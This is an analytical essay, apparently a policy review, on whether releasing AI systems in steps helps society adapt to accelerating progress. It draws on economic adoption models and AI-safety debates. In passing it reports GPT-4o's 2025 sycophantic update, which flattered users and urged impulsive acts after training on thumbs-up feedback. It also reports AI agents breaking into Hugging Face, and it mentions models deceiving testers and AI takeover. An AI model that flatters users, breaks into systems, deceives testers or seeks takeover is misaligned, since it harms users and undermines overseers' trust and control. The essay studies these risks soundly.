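In the model, people adjust only to systems they can use, but a bank can repair its software after a warning alone. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes adaptation as a repeated cycle of forecasting and assessing risks, choosing possible responses, putting them in place, and measuring how well they work. Much of this can begin before a release, although responses are harder to evaluate when nobody is using the system.

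Suppose forecasts and demonstrations allow society to absorb *b* points of unreleased capability a year. When the frontier advances faster than society can adjust, the saving from steps becomes (*a* − *b*)*T*(1 − 1/*n*). If *b* is 5, half of *a*, the saving falls from 17.5 points to 8.75. If people could learn as much from forecasts as from use, steps would have no advantage.

There is some evidence that legislators learn little from forecasts. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei writes that people in the industry who expected AI to transform most areas of policy found it hard to convince policymakers, because the systems of the time looked like ordinary consumer technology. Even willing legislators would have struggled to design good rules, since nobody knew what form the risks would take. In his account, this changed when Claude Mythos Preview made the danger to computer security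 undeniable. Amodei had an interest in the matter, because he was promoting Anthropic's legislative proposals, but his account of how legislatures respond is believable.

However, the episode does not clearly favour incremental deployment. By then the public had been using steadily improving chatbots for more than three years, and by Amodei's own account this had not been enough. Policymakers responded to a system with alarming abilities. A developer can demonstrate such abilities to legislators, or give security agencies access to the model, without putting it on general sale. The episode supports early contact with real systems for the people who have to act, and public release is only one way to arrange that.

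### If AI speeds up adjustment

An optimist can reply that AI will raise *a* as well as *g*. The same model that finds flaws in software can help repair them, and an official with a good AI adviser can understand a new technology in an afternoon. If *a* rose to 40 along with *g*, eight steps would hold the gap to 10 points, compared with 80 for one release, and releasing in steps would be as useful as it was before progress accelerated.

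A higher adjustment speed, *a*, also matters more when deployment is incremental. In the example, each extra point of *a* then reduces the final gap by 1.75 points. With a single release, a higher *a* doesn't reduce the final gap, because society has had nothing to adjust to beforehand, and only shortens the recovery afterwards.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers might help significantly but expect human brains and institutional schedules to remain the bottleneck. Officials may distrust advice from AI, or dislike it even when it is right. Procurement and confidentiality rules also make it hard for civil servants in sensitive posts in Britain and the United States to use the best models. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to remove these obstacles and train staff before the fastest period of change begins.

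Drug approval shows how an institution can slow progress. According to Amodei, a new drug typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through American or European regulation, and he expects AI to produce many more candidates for regulators to review. He argues that these would jam the system unless it is reformed. AI could also reduce the workload if regulators accepted its predictions of a drug's toxicity in place of some animal tests, or required fewer patients for each trial. But regulators have to decide in advance what evidence they will accept, and AI cannot make that decision for them. Until they do, AI adds to their workload much faster than to their capacity.

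The order in which AI capabilities arrive could matter as much as their total. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) compares several paths. On one, AI improves how people find information, make decisions and coordinate before it becomes extremely capable at everything else, so society is better equipped for what follows. On another, a "silent intelligence explosion", AI changes little until a breakthrough suddenly produces superintelligent systems in a world much like today's. This is an extreme case of a single large jump, and a developer could cause something similar by keeping all its intermediate systems private, even if its own progress had been smooth.

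This favours releasing certain kinds of system early, but a rule about step size would not distinguish them from other systems. A forecasting tool and a tool for writing malicious software could add equally to a capability index, but only the forecasting tool is likely to raise *a*. None of these works measures how fast *a* is rising. It probably rises fastest where an organisation can act alone, as when a company patches its own software, and slowest where many people have to agree.

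### Delays that nobody can shorten

Some kinds of adjustment are better described by a delay than by a speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that treaties can take years to negotiate and that political leaders usually hold office for years at a time. AI may do little to shorten either period. Nardo's figures for degrees, jobs and government projects are also durations, so they do not show how much a society can absorb each year.

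Suppose instead that society completely absorbs any release, however large, one year after it appears. After two years, the gap with the eight steps is half the gap with one release. It is 10 points instead of 20 when the frontier grows by 10 a year, and 40 instead of 80 when it grows by 40. The reduction now rises with *g* without limit. This version of the mechanism best supports Altman, since the early releases serve as notice and get slow processes started.

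But the notice has to be long enough. If the delay is five years, as Nardo's estimates suggest, and the whole series of releases takes two, society has absorbed none of them when the last one arrives, so the gap is 80 points under either policy. Faster progress shortens the time a developer takes to reach any given level of capability, which makes this failure more likely.

Slow adoption, however, can soften the shock of a single large release. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei expected AI as capable as all humans within two years, but predicted that it would displace only half of entry-level knowledge workers within five years because it would take a while to spread through society. Gradual adoption by employers would turn one release into many small changes. The model therefore overstates the shock of a single release to the labour market, though not to computer security.

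### Earlier benefits and constant change

The adjustment gap measures only what can go wrong, but releasing in steps also lets people benefit sooner. In the example with the fastest frontier, society begins to absorb the new capability after three months instead of two years. If development then stops at 80 points, society has absorbed everything after 8.25 years, compared with 10 years for the single release. Every benefit that depends on adjustment arrives 1.75 years earlier, which could matter a great deal for a medical treatment. But like the reduction in the gap, this lead stops growing once the frontier advances faster than society can adjust, because the developer gains only an earlier start.

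Constant change may also slow people's adjustment. A school that rewrites its rules on AI every three months may stop taking each revision seriously, and staff who expect a new tool to be obsolete within months have little reason to learn it. Suppose the stream of releases lowers *a* from 10 points a year to 8. The largest gap with steps rises from 62.5 to 66, which is still better than 80. But society now needs 10.25 years to absorb everything, slightly longer than with one release, so a fall of about a fifth in adjustment speed is enough to cancel the time advantage of releasing in steps. A single shock of 80 points could slow adjustment even more if it put many people out of work at once.

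If every advance is modest, people may also never agree that something serious is happening, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call the "boiling the frog" problem. They suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger point, such as when AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. A government that had committed to act at that point could respond without waiting for a shock. Without such a point, people can get used to each new model while laws and institutions stay the same and fall further behind.

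## Economic models of how fast to adopt a risky technology

The adjustment gap measures how far society has fallen behind, on the assumption that harm is certain. But people often don't know whether a new technology will cause serious harm. Adopting it slowly can also help by giving them time to find out before they depend on it.

The value of waiting to adopt a risky technology depends on whether adoption can be reversed. Trying a technology risks little if people can drop it as soon as it proves harmful. If they cannot, adopting it today also gives up the chance to decide later with better information. Economists call the value of keeping that chance *option value*.

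Several recent models apply this idea to AI by analyzing how widely society should use one risky technology. They differ on whether faster progress should speed up adoption or slow it down. None directly compares a series of ever stronger releases with a single large one, though a small extension of one model can.

### When time alone reveals the danger

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy of many sectors, each using either an old, safe technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a "disaster". Every sector using it then suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capability, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. A planner who counts all the costs and benefits to society decides when each sector should adopt the new technology.

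Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives at random, at a constant average rate, so each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In the numerical example, the planner starts with a 20% belief that a disaster is coming and expects that, if so, it will take 20 years on average to arrive. The belief falls to 8.4% after 20 years without a disaster and to 3.3% after 40.

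A sector should switch when the extra output it gains now exceeds the expected cost of getting stuck. That cost is the chance that disaster strikes at this moment, times the chance that the sector cannot switch back, times the present value of everything it would then lose. After some rearranging, a sector should adopt the new technology when its damage *δ*, per unit of capability, satisfies

*δ* < *α* + (*ρ* − *g*<sub>N</sub>) × [(*α* − *k*)/(*μλη*) − *k*/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>O</sub>)].

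Here *α* is the new technology's output per unit of capability, and *k* is the old technology's quality as a fraction of the new one's. The planner currently believes that a disaster is coming with probability *μ*, and if one is, it arrives at a yearly rate *λ*. A sector gets stuck with probability *η*. The discount rate is *ρ*, and the new and old technologies grow at rates *g*<sub>N</sub> and *g*<sub>O</sub>.

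The term (*α* − *k*)/(*μλη*) is today's advantage from switching, divided by the yearly chance of disaster and entrapment together. It grows with each year that passes without a disaster, because *μ* falls and the old technology drops further behind. The term *k*/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>O</sub>) is the present value of the old technology's output, which a stuck sector can no longer return to. The factor in front is *ρ* − *g*<sub>N</sub> because a loss that grows at the rate *g*<sub>N</sub> has a present value of 1/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>N</sub>) times its current yearly size, which rises as *g*<sub>N</sub> approaches the discount rate *ρ*.

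Sectors with little potential for harm adopt the technology first, and dangerous ones adopt it last. Adoption usually starts slowly and speeds up once the planner is fairly sure that it won't cause a disaster.

### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

In the numerical example, the old technology grows by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. If a disaster happened, half of the sectors using the new technology would be stuck with it, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Acemoglu and Lensman compare a new technology that grows by 2.6% a year with one that grows by 3.8%. The formula gives the following shares of sectors that should be using the new technology.

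| Year | Belief that a disaster is coming | Adoption at 2.6% growth | Adoption at 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption of the faster technology starts in about year 9, compared with about year 18 for the slower one, because the faster technology outperforms the old one sooner. The slower technology overtakes it in about year 22, stays ahead, and reaches every sector about 16 years earlier.

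Faster growth slows adoption partly because damage grows along with capability. A sector stuck with a faster-growing technology has larger losses each year than one stuck with a slower-growing technology. The present value of those losses is about 71 times their current yearly size at 2.6% growth, and 500 times at 3.8%.

Faster growth also makes a few years' delay matter less, because most of the technology's value then lies far in the future, when output will be much larger. The first ten years account for 13% of the present value of the new technology's output at 2.6% growth, but only 2% at 3.8% growth.

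These two effects compete with the faster technology's growing lead in quality. Moving from 2.6% to 3.8% growth cuts the factor *ρ* − *g*<sub>N</sub> to a seventh of its value. In year 20, the better quality raises the bracket in the formula nearly twelvefold, which more than offsets that cut. In year 40, it raises the bracket less than threefold, because both versions are well ahead of the old technology by then and the extra quality adds little to the case for switching.

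Firms left to themselves would adopt the technology much faster than the planner. In one illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that firms bear all of the damage in the safest sectors but less than half in the most dangerous. With 3.8% growth, 97% of sectors would then adopt by year 40, compared with 30% under the planner. One remedy they consider is to bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until the risk of disaster has fallen far enough, and let the rest choose freely.

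### Assumptions behind the result

The result depends on the assumption that damage grows with capability. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) repeats the calculation with damage fixed in size, and faster growth then speeds up adoption. It argues that proportional damage fits AI better, since a more capable model makes more convincing disinformation and more effective cyberattacks. That seems right for misuse, but less obviously right for harms that a mediocre model can already cause, such as students handing in work they did not write.

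The damage also has to be large. If a sector would still benefit from using the technology after a disaster, because it produces more than it destroys, faster growth means more adoption there. The planner may still wait, but only to avoid a temporary loss.

Another assumption is that evidence arrives at the same pace however fast the technology improves. Suppose instead that the faster technology's dangers become apparent twice as quickly, so that a disaster, if one is coming, arrives after 10 years on average. By the same formula, every sector should then be using the 3.8% technology by about year 39, and its adoption should stay ahead of the slower technology's throughout. So whether faster progress calls for more caution depends partly on whether it also brings evidence sooner.

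The model cannot handle the explosive growth that many people worry AI will cause. Growth has to stay below the discount rate, or the technology's total value becomes infinite and delay appears to lose nothing. Even fairly ordinary forecasts exceed this limit. Acemoglu and Lensman took their growth rates from a consultants' forecast that AI and other automation would add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points a year to American growth. With 2% initial growth and a 4% discount rate, the model can't handle an increase above 2 points. A temporary burst of very fast growth would keep the total finite, but the formula wouldn't apply because it assumes constant growth. The model therefore compares two steady growth rates and doesn't cover acceleration.

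The planner also learns nothing from adoption, which is the model's most important assumption for many kinds of harm. In the example with 2.6% growth, no sector uses the technology for the first 18 years, yet the planner learns as much in those years as if every sector had used it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They add that if early use does teach something, experiments in a few sectors may be worthwhile.

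### When only use reveals the danger

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, makes the opposite assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his model, a planner chooses how widely people may use AI in each of two periods. If the AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of possible use that the planner allows, so nobody learns anything if the planner allows no use.

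Suppose full use of the AI brings a benefit of 1 per period. If the AI is harmful, it also does damage of 3, for a net loss of 2. The planner thinks there is a 30% chance that it is harmful and values a gain in the second period at 0.9 times the same gain in the first period. Let *x* be the share of use allowed in the first period. The expected gain in that period is *x* × (1 − 0.3 × 3), or 0.1*x*.

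If people can reverse adoption, the planner stops all use on bad news and otherwise allows full use in the second period. The expected gain then is 0.7 from the chance that the AI is harmless, less 0.3 × (1 − *x*) × 2 from the chance that it is harmful and nobody has noticed. This comes to 0.1 + 0.6*x*. Over both periods, the value is

0.1*x* + 0.9(0.1 + 0.6*x*) = 0.09 + 0.64*x*.

It rises all the way to *x* = 1, so the planner should allow full use at once.

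If people cannot reverse adoption, bad news leaves the share *x* stuck with a net loss of 2 per unit. Bad news comes with probability 0.3*x*, so the expected loss is 0.6*x*², or 0.54*x*² after discounting. The total becomes

0.09 + 0.64*x* − 0.54*x*²,

which is highest when *x* is about 0.59. (The formula printed in the January 2024 draft gives 77%, but it does not follow from the payoffs in the same draft.)

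The same total can be written as 0.09 + 0.1*x* + 0.54*x*(1 − *x*), where the last term is the value of learning. More use makes the planner more likely to discover the harm but leaves less of the economy free to avoid it. That term alone would put the best share at one half, and the small expected gain from use itself, 0.1*x*, raises it to 59%.

The next table also covers the case where harm comes to light with time, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume. In those rows, the planner has a 50% chance of discovering harm by the second period, however much the AI is used. The right-hand column is for a slightly more pessimistic planner, who thinks harm is 35% likely and so expects a small loss from using the AI.

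| How the planner learns of harm | Can people reverse adoption? | Best early use, 30% belief in harm | Best early use, 35% belief in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Either | 100% | 0% |
| With time | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| With time | No | 0% | 0% |
| Through use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Through use | No | 59% | 46% |

For the planner with the 30% belief, the best early use of an irreversible technology is 0% if evidence arrives with time and 59% if it comes only from use, with everything else held the same. This difference explains most of the apparent conflict between the two models. When evidence arrives with time, the planner learns nothing from early use and becomes more committed to the technology, whereas a planner who can learn only from use gains no information by waiting completely.

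For the pessimistic planner, learning can justify a release that is expected to do harm. Without learning, she would never adopt a technology that she thought more than 33% likely to be harmful. If use is reversible and reveals whether the technology is harmful, she should accept a risk of up to 49% in the first period.

When adoption is irreversible, learning through use makes the planner with the 30% belief hold back 41%, though she would adopt fully if she could learn nothing. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary for general readers, describes the precautionary argument as "turned on its head" when only use reveals harm, which is too strong for irreversible adoption.

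Both sources of evidence exist for AI, and they suit different harms. Laboratory tests can show whether a model finds flaws in software. They are much worse at predicting how students will respond once generative AI makes their homework hard to assess, or how a new social media algorithm will change behaviour over several years. Gans uses such examples to argue that tests in isolation pick up direct effects but miss those that depend on how people react to each other.

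His model is also limited because it assumes that damage is proportional to use. This fits job losses or harm to education, but not a danger that one user can cause alone. If an AI model lets a single criminal design a pathogen, restricting use to 10% of the public reduces the expected damage by 90% only if the developer can keep the criminal out of that 10%.

### How much a small trial can teach

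Gans assumes that a trial on 10% of users has a 10% chance of exposing a harm, but a good trial might do much better. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a developer can test a system on a limited group before general release, and the first few users may provide most of the information. In one version of the model, the chance that a trial yields information is the tested share of the population raised to a power below one. If that power is one half, a trial on 1% of the population has a 10% chance of yielding information, and a trial on 25% has a 50% chance.

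With this assumption, the best early use in the irreversible version of Gans's example falls from 59% to 41%. If the power is one tenth, so that even small trials are very informative, it falls to about 11%. Learning through use therefore supports wide release only when the harm is hard to see in a small group, as with rare side effects or harms that arise from millions of people using the same system at once.

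Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, an article for a business audience, comes close to this position himself. He recommends more small-scale experiments as an alternative to pausing AI development, so that people can identify harms while they can still limit them. Guerreiro and colleagues see Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a real trial of this kind. They propose that the regulator decide whether a trial is necessary and then use its results to decide whether the developer may release the system generally.

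They prefer this two-stage approval to a tax on expected harm because developers may be more optimistic than the rest of society, and the regulator cannot observe their beliefs. A tax that would make a worried developer run a trial may not stop a confident one from releasing straight away. In their model, the short-run effects seen in a trial can differ from long-run effects, and some uncertainty always remains afterward.

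### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

A regulator rarely knows whether a harm will come to light through use or with time. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for a rule that works in either case. In their model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad for society, and it can never scale back down. The firm learns which it is both by scaling and by waiting. It gains more than society does from success, or suffers less from failure, so it accepts risks that society would refuse.

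The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly what the firm wants, so it looks for the rule with the best worst-case outcome for society. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that one such rule is an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far the firm may scale the technology by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology, and adjusts later caps in response to public evidence. The firm can do as it likes below the cap without paying a tax.

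Suppose the evidence so far supports a cap of 20. If the firm knows no more than the regulator, no rule can do better for society than the regulator's own choice, so 20 is the most sensible limit. If the firm stops at 15, it must have seen something worrying or think it worthwhile to wait for news. Since the firm is more willing than society to take risks, anything that makes the firm hold back would make society hold back too. The firm's private knowledge can therefore only improve on the outcome that the cap guarantees.

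Other rules offer the same worst-case guarantee, but a regulator would not keep to them. For example, it could combine the cap with payments that reward the firm for scaling up to it. If the firm hesitated at 15, the regulator would want to cancel the payments, because the firm might have a good reason to hesitate. A firm that expected this would not count on the money. The regulator would keep to the plain cap, because at every date it would choose the same rule if it were starting afresh. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the plain cap is the only rule that offers the guarantee and that the regulator would keep to.

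The model does not include a rate of progress, but the effect of acceleration is fairly clear. The cap depends on the evidence and on what society stands to gain or lose, not on how fast the firm can move. If the firm could scale twice as fast while evidence arrived at the old pace, the cap would stay the same and constrain the firm more. If using the technology produced the evidence, each permitted step could quickly provide the evidence needed to permit the next.

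Koh and Sanguanmoo mention side effects that appear only some time after a technology has spread. If such a side effect took two years to appear, a developer that released a stronger model every three months would release eight models before learning about the side effect from the first.

They also consider a technology that can turn from bad to good while people work on safeguards. This work gets harder as the technology spreads. Slower adoption then gives people time to fix the technology as well as learn about it, and an adaptive cap is still the best rule. This brings the model close to the argument from limited speed of adjustment.

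The worst-case standard makes the rule cautious, so a firm with good news that the regulator cannot see must wait for public evidence. The model also has only one firm, so it leaves out rivals that ignore the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limit and how to enforce it. In June 2026 they thought the 2023 call for a pause on large AI experiments looked premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which is the sort of evidence that should move an adaptive cap.

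### Why firms may try every system and commit to none

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies the standard theory of irreversible investment to a firm that can deploy AI now, run a limited pilot, or wait for the next generation. Deploying earns money at once, but the installed system may benefit only partly from later improvements unless the firm pays to rebuild it. A pilot earns nothing at first, but it builds know-how and the firm can abandon it.

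Faster expected progress can make a firm less willing to deploy. Suppose deploying in the next period has a 90% chance of being profitable, and deploying now would raise the firm's own competence by half. Faster progress then raises the value of waiting more than the value of deploying now if the installed system would capture less than 60% of the improvement. A pilot is better than simply waiting when the know-how it builds is worth more than the pilot costs.

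The result is theoretical and leaves out harm to society, but it is relevant to what a series of releases can achieve. If stronger models keep arriving, many customers may sensibly try each one without building their work around any of them. A developer would then learn less from the series than the number of releases suggests, and society would adjust less. Switching models may be easy when the software interface stays the same, so this problem is probably smaller for a chat assistant than for a system that requires a hospital to redesign its procedures.

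### From wider use to stronger systems

Acemoglu and Lensman's model is closer than Gans's to the choice between small steps and one large release, because its technology improves over time. But in this model, a sector that adopts the technology automatically receives every later version. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the "level" of a technology can represent its development as well as its spread, so a speed limit could apply to capability too. They do not say how useful a weak system is as a test of a strong one.

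An extension of Gans's example, not taken from any of these works, can show how growth changes the result. The developer has a weak system in the first period and a stronger one in the second, which multiplies both the benefit and the damage by a growth factor. If the weak system is harmful, the strong one is too. The planner still assigns a 30% probability to harm and cannot reverse adoption. Not using the weak system at all in the first period corresponds to a single large release.

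It now matters which version of the technology people are stuck with after bad news. They may have to keep using whichever version is latest. For example, a firm that has dismissed its accountants moves to the stronger system when its supplier retires the weaker one. Or they may be stuck only with the weak version, as when a developer has published a small model's weights but can still decide not to publish the next model's.

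| After bad news, users are stuck with | What can reveal harm | Best early use, no growth | Growth factor 2 | Growth factor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The latest version | Use only | 59% | 55% | 52% |
| The latest version | Use, and tests with a 50% chance | 19% | 9% | 5% |
| The weak version | Use only | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| The weak version | Use, and tests with a 50% chance | 19% | 69% | 100% |

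Without growth, the amount of early use that is worthwhile depends on where the evidence comes from. Tests that work half the time reduce it from 59% to 19%, because they provide some of the evidence without locking anyone in. Whether faster progress calls for more or less early use depends on what early users are locked into. If they must carry the harm forward into stronger versions, faster progress calls for less early use. If they are locked into only the weak version, it calls for more, since a small loss now can prevent a much larger one later. Acemoglu and Lensman find the same reversal when they assume that damage does not grow with capability.

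Altman's argument that faster progress calls for smaller steps therefore holds when the developer can still hold back the strong system after learning from the weak one, and when people who used the weak one can do without its successor. It fails when early releases create a dependence that grows with the technology. In one case, tests work half the time, users are stuck with the latest version, and the growth factor is 4. If the planner puts the probability of harm at 30%, the best policy is then to give the weak system to 5% of potential users and make one large release if nothing goes wrong. At 35%, the best policy is to give the weak system to no one, whatever the rate of growth.

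The extension assumes a fixed chance that a harm comes to light before the next system arrives, but faster progress would probably reduce that chance. When use is the only source of evidence and people cannot abandon the latest version, the value of learning is proportional to the growth factor multiplied by that chance. If progress doubles the stakes but halves the chance of learning in time, the two effects cancel, and acceleration does not strengthen the case for releasing the weak system. The calculation also assumes that a harm in the weak system predicts a harm in the strong one. If the strong system could fail in ways that the weak one could not, the weak system's clean record would not show that the strong one is safe.

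## Whether lessons from one system hold for the next

Learning from the use of one system helps only if people discover a harm before the next system arrives and what they learn still applies to it. Faster progress makes both less likely. The effect varies by harm, because some harms appear within days and others take years.

### A fault that showed within three days

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a harm that appeared within days. The company began releasing an updated GPT-4o model to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.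 ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked good on their own. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

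None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, and their results generally looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the users had been positive.

This is good evidence that use can reveal what tests miss. But OpenAI could have learned this without a wide release. Its testers had noticed something before the launch, and the small trial missed the problem because OpenAI measured whether people liked the answers. If experts had read a sample of the trial's conversations, they might have recognised the flattery before it reached hundreds of millions of people.

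The episode also shows that a small change in capability can come with a large change in behaviour. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance, but afterwards concluded that no launch is small.

The lesson carried over to later models, at least as a procedure. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and allow a release to be blocked over doubts about a model's behaviour, even when user ratings were good. Such tests remain useful for a stronger model as long as it flatters people in ways the tests can detect.

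### Harms that take months or years

Emotional reliance on a chatbot develops over many conversations, whereas people can recognise flattery in a single one. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance in April 2025, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, reproduces the company's first statement on the episode, in which it admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

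The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a randomised trial in which about 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to report more loneliness and more dependence on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonelier people may have used it more. The trial was also too short to show the effects of a year of use.

People's use of ChatGPT changed after GPT-4o launched in May 2024. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that many users had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. A test at launch could hardly have measured the effects of a habit that was still uncommon.

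Effects on employment take even longer to appear. In August 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT appeared, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers. The gap may instead be due to the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, when technology companies were also cutting back after heavy hiring during the pandemic. Firms that need to save money often stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone, so a slump in hiring would hurt young workers first even without AI.

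David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This dilemma largely did not apply to the sycophantic update, because the harm showed within days and OpenAI still had the old version. It applies much better to employment, since a firm that stopped hiring juniors in 2023 cannot get back in 2026 the experienced staff they would have become.

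Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies whose mistakes they can find quickly and correct cheaply. Releasing in small steps follows this advice only if evidence about one step arrives in time to affect the next. Developers now release models at short intervals. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, about one every ten weeks. It released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 13 months later, with several models in between. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks apart in September 2026.

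But counting releases can mislead, because two successive models may hardly differ. A better measure is how far the frontier advances before a harm shows, which is the frontier's growth rate, *g*, multiplied by the delay, *L*. The next table uses the same invented capability scale as the model of the adjustment gap. The delays for emotional reliance and employment are rough assumptions.

| Harm | Delay before it shows | Frontier's advance at 10 points a year | Frontier's advance at 40 points a year |
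|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 3 days | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 6 months | 5 | 20 |
| Fewer jobs for young workers | 3 years | 30 | 120 |

Releasing more often barely reduces these distances. It shortens the time a finished system waits in the laboratory, but the system's effects still take just as long to show. If a lesson stays valid for 20 points of further progress, people have two years to learn it at the slower rate and six months at the faster rate of 40 points a year. At the faster rate, they would learn about flattery with time to spare, about emotional reliance only just in time, and about jobs far too late.

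Acceleration therefore means that a series of releases can reveal fewer harms in time. But developers also learn from testing before release, which produced several of the most serious lessons of 2026.

### Whether progress is smooth enough

It is harder to measure how well a lesson applies to later systems than how long it takes to learn. OpenAI's case for learning from the current system, set out in its March 2025 statement on safety, depends on progress being continuous. In that case, it wrote, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". If AGI instead arrived suddenly, all developers could do is practise for that moment by treating present systems with far more caution than their abilities seemed to require. OpenAI gave this as its reason for at first withholding GPT-2, its 2019 language model.

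Brundage disputed this history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. He argued that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment, and that many safety experts welcomed it given what people knew at the time. If he is right, a developer can have good reasons to release in steps even if it expects a sudden breakthrough.

OpenAI called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future systems and training methods. Altman had already written in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that more powerful models would need new alignment techniques, along with tests to show when the current ones were failing. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz challenges the 2025 statement's assumption that progress will involve no phase changes, which are abrupt changes caused by smooth ones, as when steadily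 cooling water freezes.

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, measures a discontinuity, or sudden jump, by how many years of past progress would have produced the same gain. Chess programs made a jump in 2007 worth a little over five years of progress. Single advances worth more than about ten years seem to be rare in any technology, and AI Impacts had verified only around five of them. It found no convincing reason to expect AGI to be an exception, though it considered the question open.

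On this measure, even a large acceleration need not count as a discontinuity. If the frontier's growth rises from 10 points a year to 40, a developer that releases once a year delivers four years of progress at the old rate with each release. It would have to release nothing for two and a half years to deliver ten years' worth at once. A forecaster who had already switched to the new trend would count each annual release as one year of progress, and so see no discontinuity. AI Impacts leaves the choice of trend to judgement. But whether a lesson still applies depends on how much the system has changed, which is 40 points under either trend.

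AI Impacts similarly argues that each step in an intelligence explosion would be only a little faster than the last, so the process would not strictly be discontinuous, but it could look much like a discontinuity to people living through it.

Its discussion of copying better supports incremental deployment. A company that writes a new audio player can copy it onto millions of machines, but this causes no jump because those machines already have a slightly worse player. If a developer withholds its intermediate systems, everyone else lacks the slightly worse version, so the finished system reaches them as a jump.

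Progress that is smooth on one measure can also have abrupt effects. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ triples every year. When its IQ goes from 5 to 15, researchers publish a paper in a third-tier journal, but when it goes from 66 to 200, all of society changes. Although the rate of progress was the same in both years, nobody could have learned much about the later year by watching the earlier one.

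Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks something like this happened in evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only humans built spaceships. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a more gradual transition, replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it left easy improvements unused. AI companies want their systems to be useful and will quickly make any simple change that helps. This makes sudden jumps in commercially valuable skills less likely, but the argument applies less to skills that no company is trying to improve, such as deceiving a tester.

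### A failure that nobody can learn from

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, doubted that experience with weak systems would help with the worst failures. Altman sent him a draft of the 2023 essay, and Soares published his replies in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*. In the draft, Altman wrote that OpenAI had to deploy less powerful versions of the technology to "avoid" a situation with only one chance to get things right. Soares answered that this would not help with the one-shot problems he expected. In the published essay, Altman changed "avoid" to "minimize".

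Soares also expected a sharp change almost unrelated to whether a developer deployed continuously, so he did not think releasing systems in steps would smooth it out. He added that developers can learn about a system by studying its inner workings without releasing it. He thought that if capabilities stopped advancing, alignment researchers would still have many years of work to do on existing systems, which would mean they are short of time rather than new systems to learn from.

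Soares said he was noting these disagreements, not arguing for them. He and Yudkowsky made the full argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide the development of AI at the point where an AI becomes able to take over the world if it tries. People can learn from failures before that point, but a failure after it kills the people who would have learned. Developers therefore have to work out their safety methods before that point, and the methods have to work the first time after it.

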